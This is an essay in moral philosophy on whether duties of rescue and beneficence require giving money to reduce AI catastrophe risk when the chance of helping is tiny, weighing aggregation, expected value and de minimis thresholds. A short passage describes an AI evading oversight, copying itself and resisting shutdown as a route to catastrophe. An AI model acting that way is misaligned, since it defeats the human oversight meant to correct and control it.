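# Duties to rescue when the chance of helping is small: how much beneficence asks of us in reducing AI risk

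## Rescue, beneficence and the question raised by AI risk

A duty to rescue is a duty to save another person from death or serious harm. Beneficence is the wider practice of doing good to others, and most moral philosophers hold that everyone owes some of it over a lifetime, though they disagree about how much. Philosophers developed both ideas largely through cases in which the helper knows the help will work, such as a swimmer who can reach a drowning child or a donor whose money will buy medicine. By contrast, one person's money or work will almost certainly not prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, but if it did, it could save billions of people.

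### The child in the pond

The modern debate goes back to an example in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972), which the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote while millions of refugees in East Bengal went without food and shelter. Singer imagined walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that the walker ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer's explanation was that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Singer also gave a milder version, on which we must prevent very bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything morally significant. Singer thought even the milder version makes it wrong to buy new clothes for the look of them when the same money could keep a refugee alive. Neither version makes any allowance for distance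 or for the millions of other people who could help just as well.

One can agree about the child and still reject the principle. Non-consequentialists deny that good results alone settle what is right, but most accept a narrower duty of easy rescue, which requires saving someone from death or serious harm when this takes little sacrifice. Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, reports that virtually everybody believes in such a duty, but points out that Singer's story contains many convenient details: the child is not to blame for the danger, nobody else is there to help, and the only consequences of the rescue are a ruined suit and a child who goes home to her parents. Miller suggests that if some of these details were changed, a person may begin to wonder whether the walker still has a duty to help or only a reason to.

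The narrower duty also requires much less over a lifetime. Singer accepted that, with this much preventable suffering in the world, his argument implies that we ought to be "working full time" to relieve it. Many readers respond with the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral view must be mistaken if it requires someone to give up so much of their time, money and plans. Singer replied that the conclusion might just as well count against our ordinary standards of behaviour. That is a fair answer to someone who merely dislikes the conclusion, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks a person's own life has a moral weight that the principle leaves out.

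### Perfect and imperfect duties

Non-consequentialists often use Immanuel Kant's distinction between perfect and imperfect duties to explain why the child should have a claim on the walker that the next charity appeal lacks. In the *Groundwork* of 1785, Kant called a duty perfect if it allows no exception in the interest of inclination, meaning whatever a person happens to want. One example is the duty not to make false promises. Someone who needs a loan may not promise to repay it while intending to keep the money, however useful the money would be. In *Kant on Imperfect Duties*, Galvin (2025) draws the natural inference that imperfect duties must allow such exceptions, since otherwise the definition would not distinguish the two kinds.

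This can sound like no duty at all. The philosopher W. D. Ross asked what sort of duty we could be free to do or not as we feel inclined. The teaching guide *About the Groundwork* explains that Kant's answer came only in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he describes these as duties to have certain ends. The imperfect duty of beneficence is a duty to make other people's welfare one of one's own ends. Kant argues for it by imagining a man who considers a policy of never helping anybody. The man cannot consistently want everyone to live by that policy, because sooner or later he will need help himself. The argument rules out never helping, but it leaves open whom to help, when, and how much. Kant wrote that the duty has in it "a latitude for doing more or less", where latitude is the freedom to choose how to fulfil an imperfect duty.

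For example, someone who gave generously to a hospital last month may turn down a food bank's appeal today without doing wrong, but it would still be wrong for them to walk past a drowning child.

Kant's interpreters disagree about how much latitude the duty of beneficence allows. On the rigorist reading, which Galvin attributes to Jens Timmermann and Pauline Kleingeld, only another duty can excuse a person from an available act of help. A mother could stay home from volunteer work to look after her sick son, but not to watch a film. Galvin defends the latitudinal reading, on which she may sometimes choose the film, provided she really does count other people's welfare among her ends. Much of the argument concerns how to read particular passages, but it matters morally because the rigorist reading would bring Kant much closer to Singer. A donor who followed that reading could choose which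 good cause to support, but could not choose to spend the money on a holiday instead.

The two kinds of duty also differ in whether other people may enforce them. Baron and Fahmy, in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals*, note that for Kant nobody has a right to compel others to fulfil ethical duties such as beneficence. On Miller's account, rescue is a duty of justice, which a bystander may use reasonable force to enforce. So other people might have standing to demand help with AI risk if it fell under the duty of rescue, whereas under beneficence they could only ask, and perhaps criticise.

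### Reasons that require and reasons that permit

Kant's distinction sorts whole duties and is less useful for asking how a particular duty changes as the sacrifice it requires grows or the chance of success falls. A more recent vocabulary, which Pummer (2023) builds from two simple cases in *The Rules of Rescue*, works better for that question. In Costless Rescue, you can save a stranger's life without any sacrifice, and you must do so. In Costly Rescue, you can save the stranger only by suffering a great harm, short of death but as bad as losing your legs, and you may decline.

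Pummer explains the contrast with two kinds of reason. A requiring reason tends to make an act obligatory, and the need to save the stranger's life is one in both cases. A permitting reason, such as personal sacrifice, can make it permissible not to do what requiring reasons favour, without making anything obligatory. The risk to your legs gives you a permitting reason to stay out of danger, but you may still go in. If you do, your act is supererogatory, meaning that it is morally better than a permissible alternative but not required. Philosophers also use the term "prerogative" for a moral permission to give one's own interests and projects extra weight against the greater good.

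In a review of Pummer's book, Muñoz adds a third case, in which you can save the stranger only by crushing the legs of someone else who has not agreed to it. Now the rescue is wrong. Harm to a third party is an ordinary reason against the act, whereas harm to yourself only removes the obligation. Muñoz thinks Pummer is right about this but would like to know how harm to you can stop the stranger's need from obliging you to help, and yet leave saving the stranger the better thing to do. Muñoz prefers to trace such permissions to rights, so that you may keep your legs because they are yours.

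Pummer then extends the requiring reasons well beyond the pond case. They do not weaken when the stranger is far away or when other people could help instead, and they get stronger as the number of people one can save grows. Pummer agrees with Singer on this, but recognizes many more permissions to decline. The argument has two conditions. The helper must know that the effort will probably save lives, and the effort must be unlikely to cause significant harm. A donation to a good malaria charity plausibly meets both. A donation meant to reduce AI risk almost certainly fails the first, since it will probably save nobody, and it may fail the second. Muñoz, who admires the book, expects readers to complain most about its brief treatment of risk.

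### What an AI catastrophe is, and how likely

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people misusing them, kill a large part of humanity or permanently disempower it. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes the two broad routes that worry experts. People might turn very powerful AI into a weapon, for example by using it to develop a pathogen. Or people might lose control of a system that evades oversight, copies itself and resists being shut down. AI safety work is research, policy, advocacy or funding meant to lower the probability of such an event.

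Estimates of that probability differ enormously. Some of the most careful come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of May and June 2026. The institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if progress by 2030 is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

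In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a much higher number, putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). The survey's 2050 question covered a less extreme outcome, the death of a tenth of humanity, and allowed more than twenty years for it. Even so, Hubinger's figure is over twice the median expert's estimate for 2050 assuming rapid progress. Harford also reports on a project by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 at under 5%, close to the human experts' estimate.

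Nobody has a good method for settling the disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, gave a range of 10% to 20% in August 2026 and, in Scribner's account, said that anyone offering such numbers "is really just making a wild guess". Forecasters normally earn trust by predicting a measurable outcome, with a date, and then waiting to see whether they were right. Harford observes that waiting is a poor test when the outcome is everyone's death. Tetlock's project partly avoids this problem by also forecasting smaller disasters, which would leave survivors to check the forecasts.

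For a question about duty, however, the overall probability matters less than how much a person can change it. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. Gowers describes how Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, among the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately announced a move from mathematical research to AI safety. Gowers also admits to putting off thinking about the subject for fear of the moral responsibilities it might bring, and compares this to once avoiding Singer's book on animals after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

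A reduction of 0.1% is what a whole profession might hope for. For one person, a smaller example is more realistic. Suppose that a donor has 5,000 dollars. Given to a health charity, the money saves one life almost for certain. Given to AI safety work, it cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people by one in a billion. The expected lives saved by an act are the number of lives it would save if it succeeded, multiplied by the probability that it makes the difference:

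8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8.

So AI safety work saves more lives in expectation, eight compared with about one. The one-in-a-billion figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how 5,000 dollars affects the risk. On that assumption, the gift would lower a 10% chance of catastrophe to 9.9999999%.

### How far this is from the pond

The donor's choice would be easy if expected lives were all that mattered. But people find the pond case persuasive partly because of its details, and AI safety work differs from it in at least four of them.

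The most obvious difference is the chance of success. The walker who wades in will almost certainly save the child, while the donor who gives 5,000 dollars to AI safety work will almost certainly achieve nothing and will probably never find out whether the money helped.

Any AI catastrophe is also still in the future. The child is drowning now, in front of a particular person, and Miller ties the duty of rescue to this kind of direct encounter. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Scribner summarises it, judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, though AI agents have since acted on their own in harmful ways. A donor who waits a year might miss a valuable opportunity, or might learn enough to give the money to something better.

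Governments, AI companies, foundations and thousands of researchers can also affect the risk, most of them far more than a private donor can. According to Gowers, Tsimerman grants that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do more than the mathematicians will. Singer thought it absurd that other bystanders around the pond should lessen anyone's obligation to the child, but any one of them could save the child alone, whereas no private donor can make AI safe alone.

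Finally, the effort may do harm. The walker risks only a wet suit and a missed appointment, but AI safety work can raise the risk it is meant to lower. For instance, research that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more profitable, and so speed up the development that the donor wanted to make safe.

The size of the stakes counts against all this. The pond case involves one child and the example involves 8 billion people, and some philosophers argue for a stakes-sensitivity principle, on which high enough stakes can make help obligatory where it would otherwise be optional. The cost to the donor also matters. For a rich donor, losing 5,000 dollars may be no worse than muddying a suit, but for most people it is a real sacrifice, which gives them a permitting reason to keep the money, quite apart from the small chance of helping.

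The four differences might affect the donor's duty in three ways. They might weaken it, so that the donor still has a requiring reason to help but a smaller sacrifice is enough to excuse them. They might turn it from a duty to act on this occasion into an imperfect duty that the donor could fulfil just as well by funding the health charity. Or they might remove it altogether, making a gift to AI safety work optional.

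## How the chance of success affects a duty to rescue

Suppose a stranger is drowning and you have a rope, but to throw it you must let go of a bag of money, which the current will carry away. On a still day, the rope will certainly reach the stranger. As the wind gets stronger, the chance that it will reach them falls to 10%, then 1%, then 0.001%. At each of these chances, how much money would have to be in the bag for it to be permissible to keep hold of it?

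A simple rule is that the requiring reason shrinks in proportion to the probability of success. If you would have to give up 10,000 dollars to save the stranger for certain, you would have to give up 1,000 dollars for a 10% chance, 100 dollars for a 1% chance and ten cents for a 0.001% chance. The starting figure is arbitrary. The sums also assume that losing ten times as much money gives you a permitting reason ten times as strong, which is wrong if the larger loss would ruin you. Still, the rule fits what most people would say about the extremes. You should throw the rope even for a 0.001% chance if the bag is empty, but you need not give up your savings for a chance that small.

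Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, calls this rule Linear Discounting and concedes that it is surprisingly hard to justify. One argument for it is that the alternatives, such as ignoring every probability below some cut-off, also have problems. Lazar also argues that moral considerations belong in an outcome's value, which measures how much it matters, rather than in its probability, which measures how likely it is on the evidence. Anyone who wants an unlikely rescue to count for less than in proportion to its probability should therefore explain why it matters less and lower its value, instead of adjusting the probability.

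Lazar also gives a case in which ignorance seems to cancel the duty entirely. Someone in the world will die in the next five minutes, and you could save them by phoning with a warning, but you have no duty to phone because you cannot know whom to call. The proportional rule alone gives nearly the same result. A number dialled at random would have perhaps one chance in several billion of reaching the right person, and the bother of dialling easily outweighs a reason that small.

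### Eight expected lives and one chance in a billion

A 5,000-dollar gift to AI safety work has one chance in a billion of making the difference, which is ten thousand times smaller than the chance in the worst of the rope cases, but many more lives are at stake. If only one life were at stake, and 10,000 dollars were again the most that a certain rescue could require, the donor would have to give up a thousandth of a cent. Adding up that amount for each of 8 billion people gives 80,000 dollars, sixteen times the size of the gift.

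The main dispute is over whether the donor may do that addition. For simplicity, suppose the health charity would use the money to treat one particular patient, who will otherwise die.

| | Health charity | AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | about 1 | 8 |
| Chance of saving anyone | almost 100% | one in a billion |
| Largest rise in any one person's chance of survival | almost 100% | one in a billion |

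An aggregative view adds up benefits to different people, so it favours AI safety work by eight to one. Other views compare individuals' claims one at a time. The money would make the difference between life and death for the patient, but spending it on AI safety would raise anyone else's chance of survival by only one in a billion. The patient's claim is therefore nearly a billion times stronger than any claim on the other side, and on a view that never adds claims together, the number of weaker claims makes no difference. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, similarly argues that, for someone sceptical of aggregation, people in the very far future typically have extremely weak claims to our efforts to prevent catastrophes. Curran finds this both *ex ante*, judging by people's prospects before the outcome is known, and *ex post*, judging by how things might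 turn out for them.

Both ways of counting leave out whether people face separate risks or share a single one. Suppose each of the 8 billion people instead had a separate one-in-a-billion risk of dying from a rare disease, and 5,000 dollars would remove all these risks. The expected lives saved would still be eight, and each person's chance of survival would still rise by one in a billion. But because the risks are independent, the probability that the money saves at least one person would be about 99.97%. Everyone shares the risk of an AI catastrophe, so the gift would almost certainly save nobody, with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving all 8 billion people.

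### Repeating a small risk

Anyone who refuses to add up small claims has to explain what happens when a small risk is repeated many times. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, begins with two beliefs that most people hold. One is that you may not cure many people's headaches instead of saving somebody else's life. If you have fuel to reach only one of two islands, you should save Jones's life on one rather than cure a billion people's headaches on the other. The other belief is that you may expose someone to a negligible risk of death to give that same person a small benefit. For example, you may drive a friend to the airport to spare them the subway, although cars sometimes crash.

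Dougherty argues that these beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose a man has swallowed a poison that will give him a headache and then kill him. One antidote will certainly save his life but leave him with the headache. Another will almost certainly save his life and prevent the headache, but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing. If small risks are acceptable, you may bring him the second antidote. The same reasoning applies to another patient who arrives the next day in the same condition, and to any number of patients after that.

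After a billion patients, the chance that at least one has died is about 63%. After ten billion it is over 99.99%, and in the long run about one patient in every billion dies while the rest are spared a headache. This conflicts with the first belief, that it is wrong to trade a life for many cured headaches. Dougherty adds that if it is wrong to bring about this pattern of deaths and cures, it must also be wrong to make it nearly certain. Dougherty does not choose between the two beliefs. Dropping the first would remove a standard objection to utilitarianism, while dropping the second, that a small benefit can justify a tiny risk of death, would make it wrong to serve a guest sushi.

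The premise most open to challenge is that if an act is permissible once, it is permissible any number of times. Derek Parfit held that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when we will take it many times. Dougherty thinks this overlooks that the risks are independent. If you leave home unsure that you turned off the gas, whether you should go back depends on today's risk, not on how often you took the same risk last year.

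Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, disagrees, using the example of an office worker who brings a dog to work. One colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if the colleague and the dog got stuck in a lift together. An occasional ride is harmless enough. But if the dog's owner becomes the lift operator and brings the dog every day, the danger becomes serious, even though no single ride is riskier than before. Tenenbaum concludes that a series of acts can be wrong even if each act is permissible. That seems right about the dog, but there the risks all fall on one colleague, whereas Dougherty's risks fall on different patients, each of whom faces a risk of only one in a billion.

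This suggests another reply, that the second antidote was in each patient's interest at the time, so none of them can complain. Dougherty answers with a case in which a giant roulette wheel distributes antidotes to a billion poisoned people. You can load it with a billion doses that cure the poisoning but not the headaches, or with 999,999,999 doses that cure both. If relief from a headache is worth a one-in-a-billion risk of death, the second load gives everyone better prospects, but it guarantees that one person will die so that the others can be rid of their headaches. Most people would find that choice wrong. In a similar case from Tenenbaum, driving to a shop would release a virus that is almost certain to kill exactly one person. The risk to each of the world's 7 billion people is minute, but it would still be wrong to drive.

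These cases count against looking only at individual chances. They give less support to the donor's 8 expected lives, because in each of them the small chances add up to an almost certain death. In the donor's case, all 8 billion people depend on the same improbable event. If each 5,000 dollars had the same effect, a donor who gave a thousand times as much would still have only one chance in a million of saving anybody. Someone could therefore agree that we must add up risks when they will almost certainly kill somebody, but refuse to add up everyone's share in one improbable event. They would then have to explain why near-certainty matters so much, and how close to certain an outcome must be before we add up the chances.

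### From one person's chance to the numbers

Another argument for counting numbers responds to John Taurek, who in 1977 imagined having a drug that could save either one person or five others, and said he would flip a coin. Taurek saw no sense in calling five deaths worse than one without saying for whom they were worse. *Save the Five* starts from the premise that we ought to raise a person's chance of survival whenever doing so makes no difference to anybody else. Even Taurek's followers should accept this premise.

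Six people, numbered 1 to 6, are stranded on two islands, five on the larger and one on the smaller, and your ship can reach only one island. The roll of a die, which you haven't seen, decided who would be alone. Sending the ship to the smaller island gives person 1 a one in six chance of being saved, while sending it to the larger island gives them a five in six chance. If you consider only person 1, you should therefore choose the larger island. The same reasoning applies to each of the other five people, so you decide to save the greater number without ever comparing one person's loss with another's.

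The argument also works if you make a single choice instead of six in a row. Suppose you choose from 64 plans, one for every combination of arrangements. Every plan except saving the five would leave somebody with a one in six chance when they could have had five in six without lowering anyone else's chance. An opponent might still prefer a plan that gives one person the worse odds, because it has a one in six chance of saving everybody. But if that plan fails, it saves only four people, and it greatly reduces one person's chance just so that they survive only when all the others do.

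A more serious reply is that the argument works only while you do not know who is alone. Once you know that it is David, sending the ship to the five leaves him no chance. *Save the Five* answers that facts such as someone's name or place in an alphabetical list are too trivial to cancel a duty. It allows that knowing someone's life in rich detail might cancel it, but Taurek's view would then almost never apply to strangers.

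But the donor's choice does not satisfy the original premise. If the health charity were equally likely to save any of the 8 billion people alive, a donation to it would raise each person's chance of survival by one in 8 billion, and AI safety work would raise everyone's chance by eight times as much. But some people need the charity's medicine far more than others. Sending the money to AI safety work would slightly improve most people's chances but take a much larger chance away from the sick, which is the kind of trade between people that the argument was meant to avoid.

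Someone who cares about how many people are saved may also care about giving each person a chance. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, imagines a swimmer who can try to save either Smith or Jones. If the chances of success are 0.01% for Smith and 99.99% for Jones, the swimmer should obviously go to Jones. If they are 19.9% and 20%, it seems reasonable to toss a coin so that Smith has some hope. Lawlor infers that likely success and giving each person a chance both have value, and that either can outweigh the other. Because the example has only one person on each side, it doesn't show how to weigh a much better chance of success against a much larger number of people.

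### Why deontologists cannot simply maximise

Standard decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A donor may accept that 8 expected lives are better than one, yet deny having to do whatever is best. Deontologists hold that an act with a better outcome can be wrong, for instance because it breaks a promise, and that an act with a worse outcome can be permissible.

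Lazar finds that the usual arguments for maximising expected value assume too much for deontologists to accept. One argument is that maximisers do best on average in the long run, but a deontologist does not think good long-run results justify every choice that produces them. The argument also fits AI risk poorly, because a catastrophe that killed most of humanity would leave little long run to average over. Another argument is that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways can be described as maximising something. One requirement is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Frances Kamm's work supplies a counterexample to the same pattern in permissions. You may play golf rather than take a great personal risk to save a drowning child, and you may take that risk to save the child rather than keep an appointment, but you may not skip the appointment to play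 golf.

The deeper difficulty comes from two permissions that *Accommodating Options*, a paper on agent-centred permissions, discusses together. An agent-favouring option lets you put your own interests ahead of somewhat larger benefits to others. An agent-sacrificing option lets you give up something for yourself to provide a somewhat smaller benefit to someone else. For example, you may pay for a friend's holiday in Belgium instead of taking your own in Fiji, even if you would enjoy Fiji more than your friend would enjoy Belgium.

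Changing the values cannot produce both a permission to give and a permission not to give. Suppose the good that a gift would do has a value of 4, and the donor's 5,000 dollars have a value of 3. A maximiser must give. If the donor counts their own interests double, the money's value rises to 6, and a maximiser must keep it. Only an exact tie leaves the choice open, and the slightest change to either number would break the tie. Deontologists want the donor to be free to give or keep the money across a wide range of cases, so they have to change the rule that determines what the donor may do given those values.

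### Lazar's decision rule

Lazar therefore still multiplies values by probabilities but drops the requirement to maximise. The values can include constraints on how we treat people, as reasons that apply with special force to the person acting. For example, you have a reason not to break your own promises even to prevent others from breaking theirs. Accounting for permissions requires distinguishing what a reason can justify from what it can require, much as Pummer distinguishes permitting reasons from requiring ones.

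Lazar gives an example with runaway trolleys. You may divert a trolley from ten people onto two. If separate trolleys threaten ten strangers and your son, and you can stop only one, you may save your son. But you may not save your son by diverting a trolley onto two people. These judgments are inconsistent if we weigh the lives on a single scale, since if your son outweighs the ten and the ten outweigh the two, your son should outweigh the two. They are consistent because saving ten people can justify killing two but cannot require you to let your son die.

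Lazar calls the resulting rule COST. It always permits the act with the highest expected value. It permits a less good act only if every better alternative either would impose an unreasonable extra expected cost on you for the extra good or is better only because it benefits you. If you have a 1% chance of reaching the stranger and 5,000 dollars in your bag, you may keep hold of the bag because throwing the rope would cost you too much for the good it is likely to do. You may also throw the rope, since any benefit of keeping the bag would go only to you. In *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options*, Lazar (2020) argues that your interests have this special role because they belong to you, so it is partly up to you whether they count.

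If expected lives add up, COST makes the gift to AI safety work the donor's best act, but permits keeping the money if 5,000 dollars is an unreasonable price for eight expected lives. Giving to the health charity costs the same 5,000 dollars and does less expected good. Because the donor could switch to AI safety work at no extra cost, COST surprisingly does not permit the health gift, even if it permits giving nothing. Lazar also offers a looser rule, RJ, which compares the requiring reasons against an act, discounted by probability, with all the reasons for it, including those that only justify. RJ could permit the health gift if the patient's near-certain rescue has justifying force beyond its share of expected lives, but RJ does not settle whether the rescue has that extra force.

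A donor might instead deny that the eight expected lives add up, but Lazar admits that his approach struggles with views that restrict aggregation. Suppose no number of headaches can outweigh a life, and you must choose between treating headaches and treating a patient who might die. The headaches still count in the outcomes where the patient would survive anyway. Weighting those outcomes by their probability gives treating the headaches some expected value, so enough headaches can outweigh the patient's risk. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, argue that orthodox expected utility theory can solve such problems. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, prefers a two-stage procedure that discards acts whose expected "duty value" is too low and then maximises expected value among the rest.

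### Tenenbaum's alternative

Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should not weight wrongs by their probability. Such weighting makes sense for someone trying to bring about as much of something as possible, as an investor does with returns. But if lying is wrong because it is disrespectful, we cannot infer that a 30% chance of saying something false is 30% as disrespectful.

Tenenbaum holds that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that risk matters because it changes which acts a person can perform. Suppose you promised your wife something and, through no fault of your own, cannot remember what. Your most likely promise may have been to buy yogurt, but you cannot intentionally keep the promise by buying it, and you have no duty to buy it just because doing so has the highest "expected promise keeping". Likewise, killing someone, endangering someone and exposing someone to a trivial risk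 are different kinds of act under different rules, although no exact probability separates them.

Tenenbaum supports this with the example of a boat that can reach only one of two bays, each with three people drowning in it. The chance of arriving in time is 98% for one bay and 97% for the other. Tenenbaum thinks you may flip a coin, even with twenty people in each bay. A theory that multiplies lives by probabilities cannot easily explain why the larger number makes no difference. Tenenbaum's view is convincing for small groups, where flipping a coin instead of choosing the bay with the better chance loses an average of 0.015 lives with three people in each bay and 0.1 with twenty. With a million people in each, it would lose an average of 5,000 lives, and flipping the coin seems harder to justify.

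The rope case is a harder test for Tenenbaum's account. When the chance of saving the stranger is 10%, you do not know that you can save them, so on his account you cannot yet intentionally save them, only try to. Yet surely you must try if the bag is empty or holds a few dollars. Tenenbaum accepts that the likelihood of success can affect what we must do, but the rules he sketches are about imposing risks on people, and he does not work out one for long-shot attempts to help them. Under such a rule, a throw with a 10% chance might count as an attempted rescue, and a one-in-a-billion gift as something else, perhaps a contribution to public safety. The donor's duty would then depend on what we owe to projects of that kind, and multiplying by 8 billion would not make the gift a rescue.

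## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

We often leave small risks out of our decisions. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, gives the example of driving to the shops for a missing ingredient, when few people consider that they might kill somebody on the way. A de minimis threshold, named after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles, would turn this habit into a rule by setting a probability below which a person may ignore a possible outcome. If one in a billion is below the threshold, a donor may disregard the chance that 5,000 dollars will prevent an AI catastrophe, whether or not the estimate of eight expected lives saved is correct.

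### Why people want a threshold

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares two charities. Charity A saves one person for certain, and Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which is ten lives in expectation. Many people would choose B. But anyone who maximises expected value must keep choosing the less likely outcome as its chance shrinks, provided the number of lives grows to match. Charity Z has one chance in 10^26 of saving 10^27 people, again ten in expectation. Someone who gives to Z instead of A lets one person die for a chance about the same as that of correctly guessing 86 coin tosses in a row.

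In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the sure good.

Smith's version of a well-known puzzle is uncomfortably close to the donor's choice. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people if you refuse. You do not believe the threat, but you cannot rule it out. If there is one chance in a billion that it is real, keeping the wallet leads to several deaths in expectation, so under expected utility theory you should hand it over. The donor faces almost exactly the same numbers. One could reply that there is some evidence that AI safety work lowers a real risk and none that the stranger commands any missiles. That reply seems right, but anyone who uses a threshold that depends only on the size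 of the probability has to treat the two cases alike.

Non-consequentialists have another reason to want a threshold. Someone who thinks that no number of headaches can outweigh a death might treat death as infinitely bad. But then any risk of death above zero would also be infinitely bad, so it would be wrong to drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache pills, given the slight risk of a fatal crash. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, uses a threshold to avoid this result. The driver may ignore the risk of a crash and still hold that a certain death is worse than any number of headaches.

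Rejecting fanaticism has a drawback, however. In another of Kosonen's cases, the devil visits someone with a year to live and offers ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and immediate death otherwise. The next offer is a hundred years, with a probability only 0.1% lower. Each trade looks like a good one, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is less than one in 10^21. To justify stopping somewhere along the way, one must either accept that a tiny drop in probability can sometimes outweigh any increase in the prize, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

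Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that we cannot avoid this choice for any type of good. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, is less worried, because some of the arguments against moderate views also count against fanaticism. If Barrett is right, the difficulty of finding a perfect threshold is a poor reason to accept fanaticism.

### How low the threshold might be

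In 1777 the French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed ignoring probabilities below one in 10,000. He chose this figure because he thought that a man of 56 has no fear of dying on any given day, and his mortality tables put the chance of such a death at about one in 10,000 (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca 2010, *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*). He used the threshold to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected prize is infinite, but only because of very long runs of tails that almost never happen. When Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, the average prize was about 5 écus.

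One in 10,000 seems much too high as a general threshold for ignoring a probability. A man who ignored a one in 10,000 risk of death every day for a year would be ignoring a 3.6% chance of dying that year.

Risk analysts have often suggested one in a million instead. The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks the boundary is vague, which would explain why people disagree about one in a million. But he thinks nobody doubts that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. The US Food and Drug Administration once described the estimated cancer risk from the dye Orange No. 17, one in 19 billion, as de minimis. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, holds that we should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes, but sets the threshold far lower than Buffon did, at about one in two quadrillion.

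The donor's one-in-a-billion chance is in the middle of this range. It is 100,000 times smaller than Buffon's threshold and 1,000 times smaller than one in a million, but 1,000 times larger than one in a trillion and two million times larger than Monton's figure. So even Monton, one of the main modern defenders of ignoring small probabilities, could not dismiss the gift to AI safety work as too unlikely to help.

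### Negligible risks that add up to a death

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that no threshold for ignoring small probabilities works. Their first premise is that whether a risk is negligible depends on how many people bear it. If each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the risk might seem negligible in a community of 100 people, where it means 0.01 expected deaths. For 8 billion people, it means 800,000 expected deaths.

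We have to decide whether to apply a threshold to each small group separately or to everyone together. Suppose that a chemical in drinking water gives each person one chance in a million of dying, and that regulators treat this risk as negligible if no more than 1,000 people are exposed. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance of even one death is about 0.1%, so the council ignores it. But if 10,000 such towns do the same, 10 million people drink the water, and the chance that somebody dies is over 99.99%. Lundgren and Stefánsson's second premise is that a practically certain death cannot be negligible, so applying the threshold to each town separately gives the wrong answer.

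The alternative is to apply the threshold to the total risk to the whole population. But the chemical may go on killing people for generations, and companies will add other chemicals to the water. A regulator would have to estimate the total risk over time, including risks that nobody has created yet. The third premise is that people with limited time and knowledge cannot do this. Lundgren and Stefánsson conclude that a threshold either lets us ignore a death that is sure to happen or is impossible to apply, and that letting people choose between the two ways of applying it would produce contradictory advice.

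The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Nobody can calculate the total exactly, but a council can often tell whether a risk is a one-off or one that thousands of other councils are also about to accept. That rough judgement would be enough to make it think again about the water.

The argument also must be adjusted to apply to AI. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone at once, so dividing humanity into towns does not make the risk in any one town smaller. But people can divide the effort to prevent it among many donors or over many years, until each contribution looks too small to matter.

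### Ignoring outcomes, states or tails

Lundgren and Stefánsson have a second objection, which applies only if we ignore small risks completely. In their example, two playground paints are equally good, except that one contains a chemical that could cause cancer in a child with a very rare condition. If we treat that risk as zero, we have no reason to prefer the safer paint. In *Ignoring the Improbable*, the first paper in the thesis on deontological decision theory, Barrington raises the same objection using a vaccine that turns pink when someone adds a chemical to it. The pink dose is a hundred times more likely to kill the patient, but if both risks are below the threshold, the doctor has no reason to avoid the pink dose.

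Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, suggests a simple repair, which is to break ties between options using the full calculation, small risks included. This gives the right answer about the paint and the vaccine, but it does less well with Barrington's example of a car that will set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hits anyone. If the chance of hitting someone is small enough to ignore in an ordinary car, it is small enough to ignore in this one. Under the repair, the driver should choose the ordinary car if the two options tie, but if the nuclear car were a minute faster, there would be no tie and the driver would be allowed to take it.

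There are several ways to discount small probabilities, and they have different implications for the donor. The simplest version that Kosonen describes assumes that very improbable outcomes will not happen and then maximises expected value. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000 and the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. The catastrophe is far too likely to ignore, whether or not the donor gives, so it stays in the calculation. The gift lowers its probability by one in a billion and therefore still saves eight lives in expectation.

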